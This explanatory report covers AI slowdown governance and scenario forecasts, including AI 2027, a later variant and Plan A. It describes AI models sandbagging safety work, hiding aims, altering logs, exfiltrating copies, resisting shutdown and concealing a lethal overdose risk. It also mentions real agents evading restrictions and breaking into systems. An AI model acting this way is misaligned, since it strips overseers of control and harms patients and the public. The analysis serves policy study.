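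China says that AI should remain under human control and that countries should develop it together. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July he had said in Shanghai that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing countries build their own AI abilities. He has also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

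China has not committed to a slowdown in any of these statements. Open-source models would also make a pause harder to enforce, because developers cannot recall copies that other people already have. China's government has legal power over the release of models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment, but exempt systems not offered to the public. China opposed the November chip restrictions and threatened countermeasures.

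### Europe, the American states and local authorities

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Unlike the American order of June, this power rests on a law written for AI, so companies can see in advance what the Commission may require. But it covers only access to the European market, so a company under such an order could keep training elsewhere and using the model internally. The order would slow development only if the company needed its European revenue to pay for the next model, or chose to fix the problem first.

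California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law imposes similar duties from January 2027. These reports could reveal a trigger event that a company would rather not disclose, but the duty to report doesn't require a company to stop development.

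On 3 September, five legislators who sponsored the laws called on the leading developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" as a way to slow development. Under the proposal, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the companies would negotiate the framework together and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their own laws also do not let a state hold back a training run, which gave them more reason to ask the companies.

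Local authorities' decisions about data centres take longer to have an effect. A pause on approvals, such as the one in Texas, may slow AI progress only months or years later, when a developer would have started using the new data centre.

| Power | Could it stop a training run? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on models | Not directly, though an order could bar foreign researchers from the work | Anthropic withdrew two models in June; Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
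| US export controls on chips | Yes, if a foreign developer cannot get enough chips | The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November |
| EU power over general-purpose models | No; it covers access to the European market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Laws in California and New York | No; they require published safety plans and incident reports | California's is in force; New York's follows in January 2027 |
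| White House accord | No; it provides for monitoring, audits and board oversight | Six companies signed it on 29 September |
| US–China incident channel | No; it would carry warnings | Agreed in principle |
| Local approval of data centres | No, but it can delay the computing power for later runs | Texas has paused approvals |

None of the powers in the table has yet halted a training run at a leading American company.

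### Open letters

Researchers have tried to influence the pace of AI development through public letters, though they have no legal power over it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter that called on developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the text in Longterm Wiki, the signatories, who included Elon Musk, argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

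No leading developer paused. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, within four months, and OpenAI went on to train more powerful models. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, but it did not stop development either.

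"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, differed from both in its signatories, who worked for the leading AI companies, and in its request. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to pause. They said that society might need more time if AI began to automate AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause but did not want a pause.

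akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. thezvi noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

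These numbers are large for a public statement but small as a share of staff. Andrew Trask estimated from LinkedIn's employee counts that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The share among researchers may be higher, because the counts include people in every kind of job. A signature is also weaker evidence of dissent when the head of the company has signed, because the employee is not defying anyone.

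### What the signatories disagreed about

Seventy signatories had left public comments by the end of the first day. They disagreed about much that the letter's wording left open, including how soon a slowdown might be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

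Some commenters doubted that pacing would work. Danny Sawyer of Google expected it to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a method studied in advance to one invented in a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, which would "slow access without slowing the frontier". His objection fits the June export-control order, which took two models away from customers without preventing Anthropic from training the next one.

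They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately because she considered the risks too serious for voluntary commitments. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter but thought the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. That condition could rule out a unilateral American pause, which Clyde might accept because of his fears.

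Even the word "slow" had no settled meaning. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took it to mean shifting more of the industry's effort to safety research without reducing the overall rate of research and development. A survey that counted all the signatories as supporters of a slowdown would group together people who want quite different things.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the letter as too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi shared some of his concerns but defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Because the wording is vague, the letter gives forecasters good evidence of support for preparing to slow down, but much weaker evidence of support for actually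 slowing down.

OpenAI endorsed the letter, writing that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. Axios reported that OpenAI had also helped shape the letter's wording. The letter was therefore partly a product of the companies, not simply pressure from their staff.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

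Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he probably gave up money. That makes his resignation stronger evidence of sincere alarm than a signature, which requires little sacrifice.

Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by LinkedIn's count, so it could replace one researcher who resigned. Resignations would delay a training run only if many people left together or if someone left with knowledge that nobody else had. Otherwise their effect depends on whether executives, legislators or the public respond to the warnings of those who left.

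### From the staff letter to the White House

The path from the July letter to the September accord is the clearest example of staff concerns reaching the government. The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. The state legislators called for a pacing framework on 3 September. On 12 September Amodei published his three-step proposal, which began with outside evaluators. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies joined Trump in signing the accord, which included independent audits.

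The order of events does not prove that the letter led to the accord. The Hugging Face breach alarmed both companies and officials, and it might have produced a similar agreement without the letter. The accord includes voluntary outside scrutiny of the companies, but it leaves out the letter's one request, an international effort to build tools for pacing AI. Seven weeks later, Trump used his speech in Shenzhen to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

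## The committee vote in AI 2027 and its later variant

The decisions of 2026 were spread among many people, each with power over one part of the work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario forecast, reduces most of this to one vote. In October 2027, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether an American company may go on using its most powerful model. The scenario has two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both, but in opposite directions. AI wipes out humanity in 2030 in one ending, while humans stay in control in the other.

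### How the authors wrote the scenario

The five authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times, until they had a story they found plausible. They were not aiming for any particular ending, and this process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

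The two endings are therefore different kinds of forecast. The race ending is what the authors thought most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the course of events most likely to leave humans in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in their notes that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is not a sound basis for estimating how well a vote to slow down would usually turn out, since the authors chose its events partly for the outcome they led to.

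The authors also have less confidence in the part of the story that includes the vote. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and they thought that year's progress could be up to five times faster or slower than they described. For October, they were guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still wrote a concrete story because they thought it would be far more useful than a general claim that such a system would find some way to win. The dates follow roughly what they considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were somewhat later.

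### The decision of October 2027

The company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it have made the company's progress on algorithms about fifty times faster.

OpenBrain's researchers find several signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to the model, it does better on some safety research tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes that read the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The researchers have also built test models with hidden aims and found that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably reveal or remove those aims.

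This evidence does not prove that Agent-4 is hiding its aims from OpenBrain. The probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has good reason to think about deception when it does safety research. The test models show only that a model could hide its aims.

The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have its predecessor, Agent-3, design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a unilateral pause could give China the lead. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

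The White House is alarmed by the memo and worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, made up of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when the company's employees protest.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be hostile, so continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. They say the government could protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and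 they consider both unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

Both sides accept that the evidence is uncertain, but they disagree about whether it would be worse to trust a hostile model or to shelve a loyal one and lose the lead. More testing could reduce the risk of trusting a hostile model, but it takes time, and those who fear losing the lead think there is none to spare. The compromise appeals to people in the middle because it seems to address both dangers, but the suspected model would still be doing the research.

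The OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who vote also have a personal interest in the result. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project pointed out that they would lose a lot of power if they slowed the research.

### What follows each vote

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but the problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November, Agent-5 understands the company's internal politics so well that it can keep the committee from seeing any evidence that might lead it to stop.

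By then DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States will use AI to overthrow his government, and his safety researchers have convinced him that the technology may be out of control. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause treaty, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

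The President's refusal of a treaty binding both the US and China takes up only a few lines, but it may matter as much as the committee's vote. The main argument against slowing down in October was that China would take the lead, and the treaty would have largely removed that objection. The race in this ending continues partly because the leading side wants to win, so a forecaster cannot assume that an offer of coordination would be enough to stop it.

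After the committee's vote in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that they can no longer coordinate in secret. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leaders shut the model down only after this questioning. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so even after the vote OpenBrain develops AI far faster than any company does today.

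OpenBrain still loses its lead. To make up for this, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Without this second decision, the first might have let DeepCent win.

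In December 2027 American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Their engineers think they could enforce an agreement, but neither government is convinced that verification would catch the other cheating, and neither wants to appear to give in. The talks fail. In February 2028 the President again chooses to race rather than make a deal. In April some safety researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain relies on a superintelligent model to design its successors, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The two countries agree to a treaty only in July, after their AIs have negotiated it and the Chinese AI has secretly betrayed its own government.

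Decision-makers in the slowdown ending keep choosing to race after the committee has voted to slow down. Of these choices, AI 2027 shows both outcomes only for the committee's vote. It does not include a version in which the committee votes to continue and the President accepts China's treaty, so readers cannot determine from the scenario how much the vote matters compared with the later decisions.

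Kokotajlo and colleagues also stated twice, in appendices, that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they do not endorse many of the choices that follow. They think the ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align AI, on luck, and on virtuous people winning power struggles. It also leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence, and they consider it plausible that the members would keep that power permanently.

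### The arithmetic of ten votes

AI 2027 does not give the committee's size, but a 6–4 vote implies ten members if nobody abstains. Changing one vote would produce a tie, and changing two would lead to the other ending.

A simple model shows how sensitive such a vote is. Suppose that each member independently favours slowing down with probability *p*. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten do so is

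C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten. Adding the results for *k* = 6 to *k* = 10 gives the chance of a majority for slowing down. At *p* = 0.5, all 1,024 possible combinations of votes are equally likely. In 210 of them exactly six members favour slowing down, in 120 seven do, in 45 eight, in 10 nine, and in one all ten. The total is 386 combinations, or about 38%.

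| Each member's chance of favouring a slowdown | Majority to slow down | Tie | Majority to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% | 20% | 17% |

When each member's chance of voting to slow down rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of a majority rises by 25 percentage points. So a forecaster who estimated every member's chance to within ten points could still be far off about the result. If fear of losing power lowered each member's chance to 40%, the committee would vote to slow down only about one time in six.

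The scenario has no rule for a tied vote, which would happen about a quarter of the time if each member were equally likely to vote either way. If a tie meant no change, OpenBrain would keep using Agent-4, which would raise the chance of continuing from about 38% to about 62%. If the chief executive broke the tie, his compromise would probably win.

Real committee members would also not decide independently, since they hear the same briefing and talk to each other. Suppose the committee finds the evidence convincing half the time, and each member has an 80% chance of favouring a slowdown when it does and a 20% chance when it doesn't. Each member's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of a majority for slowing down rises to about 49%, and the chance of a tie falls below 3%. The chance of a 6–4 result in either direction falls from 41% to 9%. The close vote in the scenario illustrates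 how easily the decision could have gone the other way, but a real committee would more often produce a clear majority.

The committee also excludes most of the actors who could change the result. Three months before the vote, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow the company down, but it already has the President's support. Allied governments demand a pause but have no vote. Congress issues subpoenas but has no part in the decision, and no court issues an order. Any of them might delay or overturn a real decision, so the chance that the committee votes to slow down differs from the chance that development slows.

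### Three close rivals and a model that resists

AI Futures Project later changed two of these assumptions. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, and assumed that Agent-4 would try to survive a shutdown.

The competition at first makes the companies less willing to slow down, because any that did would lose to the others. It also pushes them to sell their newest models sooner. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine, and the model removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive-care patients die. According to its logs, the model had identified the overdose risk but did not report it to the engineers.

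This trigger event leads to the story's first pause. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress requires developers to hand over their most advanced models for national security testing and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. So when someone leaks the memo about Agent-4 in October, the public and the government are already prepared to act.

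In the later variant, the President decides without a committee vote. He orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for hidden aims. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own logs and casts doubt on its accuser, Elara-3. But the government's experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and that further training would probably not fix it. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4, and lets Elaris keep using Elara-3 under strict controls.

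A close rival makes each company less willing to stop by itself, but it also makes it easier for the government to shut down a dangerous model. Shelving Agent-4 in *AI 2027* means returning to a much weaker model, while the United States in Veld's story has another advanced one. Veld was also more optimistic than his colleagues about aligning AI, and thought that having more developers made it more likely that at least one would succeed.

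The order comes too late, because Agent-4 had expected to be caught and had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. With that copy's help, DeepCent overtakes the American companies. DeepCent eventually freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has smuggled itself onto other computers. The President then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and sets up an Oversight Committee. In *AI 2027*, such a committee makes its decision weeks earlier than this. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to other governments, and more than a dozen accept.

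After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China, the countries sign a treaty. They shut down most of the world's AI data centres for a few months and later replace the ban on development with a limit on its speed. Many researchers want a coordinated pause followed by a slowdown, but the three leading AIs secretly arrange this one, and two of them receive three-quarters of outer space in return. Veld noted that the treaty's verification methods work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

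It is hard to tell how much of the difference in the October decision comes from the extra rivals. Veld kept the dates from *AI 2027* because changing too much at once would confuse the analysis, but he also assumed a somewhat more competent government, which alone might explain why the President acts. The similar endings are also weak evidence, since Veld borrowed the idea of an AI-enforced treaty from the earlier scenario. He said he did not know whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination.

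### How the scenarios compare with 2026

| | *AI 2027* | The later scenario | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Leaked memo about a model's hidden aims | Four deaths, then a leaked memo | Mostly models' own actions, such as breaking into other companies' systems |
| Who decided | Committee of company leaders and officials | The President | Mostly company executives |
| Closest rival | A Chinese company two months behind | Two American companies one month behind | Other American companies, rarely more than a few months apart |
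| What stopped | Agent-4, after further investigation | Agent-4, at OpenBrain and then at DeepCent, though copies escaped | Particular training runs, internal uses and releases |
| What came next | A less capable model | A rival's model, then a treaty | Most training resumed within weeks |

October 2027 has not yet arrived, so comparing the two scenarios with real events can show only whether they predicted the right kinds of decision. They predicted that competition would be the main argument against a pause, and it has been. They also predicted that insiders would raise the alarm through a leak. The employees who signed the July letter and Jacob Coxon later did raise the alarm, but in public.

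*AI 2027* is less accurate about who acts first. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders will not shelve a suspicious model until the government steps in. In reality, OpenAI stopped internal use of a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions before any official ordered it to. The real trigger events were also easier to interpret. OpenBrain's committee has to judge signs of what a model might be planning, but in the Hugging Face breach the agents had already broken into another company.

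The government's role in 2026 was closer to Veld's version. Its most forceful step, the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, came from the executive branch without a vote. The White House accord calls for oversight committees, but they belong to each company's own board. In the race ending, China offers concessions in return for a pause, but it made no such offer in 2026.

Companies paused well before the date in the scenario, and over much less capable models, even though the technology has developed more slowly than the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure covers only predictions for 2025, almost two years before the vote, and does not measure political developments. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about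 twice as fast as a year earlier. This is not the same measure as Agent-4's fifty-fold acceleration, but it suggests how far real systems were from the one in the story.

These pauses don't disprove the race ending, because executives who accepted them in 2026 might still refuse one like the pause OpenBrain's committee considers, which puts much more at risk. A company that stops some training for two weeks can expect to keep its place. OpenBrain has a two-month lead and makes about a year's progress on algorithms every week, so even a short stop could put it behind.

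### Objections to the politics

Commenting on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo agreed that it was a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He said that it would probably find some way to resist. This affects the forecast of the decision as well as its consequences, because a committee that expected a model to escape might vote to stop it earlier, or might be afraid to try.

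Another objection is that Congress and the courts do too little in the story. In a note to an earlier part, Kokotajlo and Lifland described both as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President. This view fits Congress, which so far has not stopped a training run, better than it fits the courts. Perez's study of AI incidents found 41 in which a court order halted the system. Those systems were already in use, and a judge would find it harder to assess a secret model in a few weeks, but a company or a state could still ask for an order delaying the committee's decision.

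A reader of Veld's scenario argued that the public and the government would care much less than Veld assumed. The reader cited two polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and expected people to forget four hospital deaths within days. He thought it would take about 10,000 accidental deaths to change policy so sharply. Kokotajlo had already said that the political upheaval felt a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, but he took both seriously because similar things often happen in the role-play exercises his group runs.

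The events of 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work over computer break-ins, so their leaders did not need thousands of deaths to act. But the reader was mainly talking about politicians and voters, and the government responded with only a voluntary accord. A trigger event that makes a company pause may still be far too small to produce a law or a treaty.

Another reader wanted the scenario to name real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behave differently and a forecast should depend on which is ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues had invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out any one company. This keeps the story from becoming an accusation, but it also removes information a forecaster needs. OpenAI and Google responded very differently to similar break-ins in 2026, so a model of the decision has to include which company is in the lead when the warning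 comes.

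## Scenarios that compare or recommend policies

*AI 2027* was a prediction and did not recommend most of the choices in its more hopeful ending. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction." The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do.

A scenario that predicts a decision has to show why the people involved would make it, so readers of AI 2027 can reasonably ask whether a real committee would vote as the fictional one does. A scenario that recommends a policy instead assumes the decision and works out what would follow. This makes it a conditional forecast, and a forecaster has to estimate the chance of the decision separately.

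*AI 2040* mixes recommendations with predictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explained that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and obstruct it when that benefits them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that readers should treat events other than the main recommendations as predictions of what would happen if governments followed those recommendations. Some events are partly recommendation and partly prediction. For example, the authors recommend that governments share AI's profits with the public, including people abroad. Foreigners receive less than Americans in the story because the authors thought that was more realistic, although they would prefer equal shares in the long run.

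### The president's choice

In the story, AI in 2027 and 2028 is more capable than today's but still needs people to manage it. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election, and the next president has to choose among five plans. Without decisive action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

| Plan | American AI companies | China |
|---|---|---|
| D (default) | Automate their own research as fast as they can | The United States races it |
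| C (burn the lead) | Accept safeguards that cost at most a few months | The United States races it but spends part of its lead on safety |
| B | Accept similar safeguards | The United States also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Continue at a slower pace, without rapid self-improvement | The two countries make a deal that each can verify |
| S (shut it all down) | Stop creating new models but may run existing ones | The two countries agree to a long halt |

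The authors also wrote short scenarios for the plans they rejected. In plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate but fail to agree, because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. A forecast of whether Washington would want a deal therefore leaves out the harder decision of whether to let China inspect American data centres. The White House accord of September 2026 falls far short of such inspection, since each company brings in its own auditor.

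### What the deal would do

Plan A rests on four principles. Buying time is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Companies would keep making progress, but at roughly the pace of recent decades, and would reach superintelligence around 2040.

Under research transparency, companies would publish how they train their models, including the design, methods and values they try to instil, but customers' conversations would stay private. Broad diffusion means letting other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls all the best AI. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the slower pace and published research.

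Reversibility is meant to deal with the compute overhang, the stock of chips that would build up during the slowdown. If the deal failed, companies that resumed racing in 2033 could do in a month what would have taken a year in 2029. The proposal would therefore let each country destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The two countries could also build data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where seizing them would be less likely to start a war.

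The plan is mainly a slowdown, but it includes two pauses. Development stops for about six months in 2029 while the countries set up verification. It stops again when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. Astral Codex Ten puts this second pause in the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo, in the interview, puts it in the late 2030s. Researchers then use those systems to work on alignment for as long as necessary.

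Even with a slowdown, the authors expect enormous economic change. In their scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

### How verification would work

Verification begins with tracking chips. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to a licensed data centre. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and could look for large data centres by their size and electricity use. Astral Codex Ten reported the authors' estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of useful computing power sits in large data centres.

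The countries would then separate data centres that serve customers from those that train models, and publish activity logs from the training centres in real time. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits. Auditors might also fail to recognise dangerous work presented as safety research, whereas rival companies and outside scientists would have the skill and a reason to spot it. His co-authors were less insistent, and some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

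Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The 80,000 Hours summary estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Preparation time is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. A president who wanted this deal in 2029 would need engineers to start by about 2027.

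Chip smuggling could prevent an agreement even if both governments wanted one. If China's government did not know where smuggled chips were, it could not prove that they weren't in a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them, because poorly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

### A secret Chinese project

In one branch of the scenario, China signs the deal and builds a hidden data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. The data centre holds the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 0.25% of the world's supply of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

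*Additional Research for Plan A* estimates that China could have diverted between 0.1% and 1.4% by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage that a reader quoted. The range covers 80% of the outcomes the team considers possible, and assumes that China starts a year in advance and the United States carries out its part competently. The team also said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the analysis needed more work.

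Some people fear that even a small secret project could quickly produce superintelligence. Kokotajlo replies that if a project with so few chips could do it in two years, a leading company with far more could probably do it in a few months, so a race without a deal would be even more dangerous. This is a good reply to people worried about losing control of AI, but a weaker one to people worried about China, because the United States would probably win a race, whereas under the deal a successful cheater would be ahead of everyone else.

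A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that China would gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. But China would also get that benefit by complying. Cheating adds only a small chance of a secret breakthrough, and it puts the deal at risk if the United States finds out.

### The authors' probabilities

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) reported that the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the remaining 85% gives a roughly 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

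Kokotajlo also thinks that people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the current race continued. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe without Plan A is 50%. The overall chance is then

(*p* × 0.15) + ((1 − *p*) × 0.50),

where *p* is the chance of adoption. At *p* = 5% the result is about 48%, and at *p* = 20% it is 43%. On these numbers the plan would greatly reduce the danger if governments adopted it, but it barely changes the overall forecast because they probably won't.

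The difference between 15% and 50% also exaggerates what the plan itself would achieve. Governments able to negotiate and keep such a deal would probably handle other dangers better too, so some of the lower risk would come from having more capable governments.

A comment on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the team, put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. It gave a covert project only about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected in that time. If these estimates are consistent with Kokotajlo's 15%, at most three in ten failed deals would end in catastrophe. The true share would be lower because some catastrophes would happen while the deal was still working. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous model by mistake, especially in the early years.

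### Testing a plan by writing it out

Scenario scrutiny is a method of testing a policy by writing out its consequences year by year, including who acts, when, and how everyone else responds. This can reveal what a proposal leaves out. For example, someone writing a scenario for "pause until AI is safe" has to specify what happens to the unused chips in the third year and who decides that the pause can end.

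*Additional Research for Plan A* explained that writing a scenario helps because most proposals are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which can hide their difficulties and contradictions. The team wanted people to write competing scenarios for other plans, including less desirable ones that are easier to carry out, and was considering prizes for useful follow-up work.

Writing out several years of a slowdown, as Plan A does, makes the compute overhang hard to miss, and the reversibility principle exists to deal with it. Including dates also shows whether a plan would start in time. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that the deal would come too late.

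The method cannot show that a plan is likely. The same people invent the policy and everyone's reaction to it, so a mistaken view of politics can affect every year of the story without anyone noticing. The team acknowledged that American domestic governance was outside its main expertise and was one of the parts it was least sure about. Comparisons between plans can also be unfair, because readers can find many more faults in a plan with dates and details than in a slogan.

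### Other ways to set out the choices

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI and lists the most important research questions for each. It favours one in which countries first build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide) and later use it for a coordinated halt. In another, the US government runs a national project that races to build advanced AI and take control of its development everywhere. In the third, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do today. In the fourth, countries threaten sabotage to slow each other down.

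Building the off switch is a separate step from deciding to use it. A government could support building it without having decided whether a halt is necessary, as many signatories of the July staff letter did. Without the switch, a government that wanted to stop AI worldwide might be unable to. Someone forecasting a halt should therefore estimate the probability of each step separately.

MIRI has also drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely. The draft comes with proposals for finding existing chips, stages by which countries could move towards the agreement, and a commentary that relates it to existing agreements. Unlike a story, a legal text has to define what each country must do, but it doesn't have to explain why a president would sign or how voters would react five years later.

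The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* treats both the technology and policy as uncertain. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre's researchers developed five scenarios using expert consultation and morphological analysis, a method of listing the main uncertainties and combining their possible values into different futures. The themes include a plateau in AI's abilities, growing corporate power, competition between countries and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. In each scenario, the researchers looked for the points at which policymakers would have to make a decision.

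In the plateau storyline, development slows without anyone choosing to pause, so a forecaster who counted every slowdown as a decision by AI companies or governments would get this case wrong. Businesses adopt AI slowly, the expected economic transformation does not arrive, and private investors stop funding huge training facilities. So far investors have kept funding them, as Anthropic's stock-market listing showed.

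| Work | What it leaves open | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
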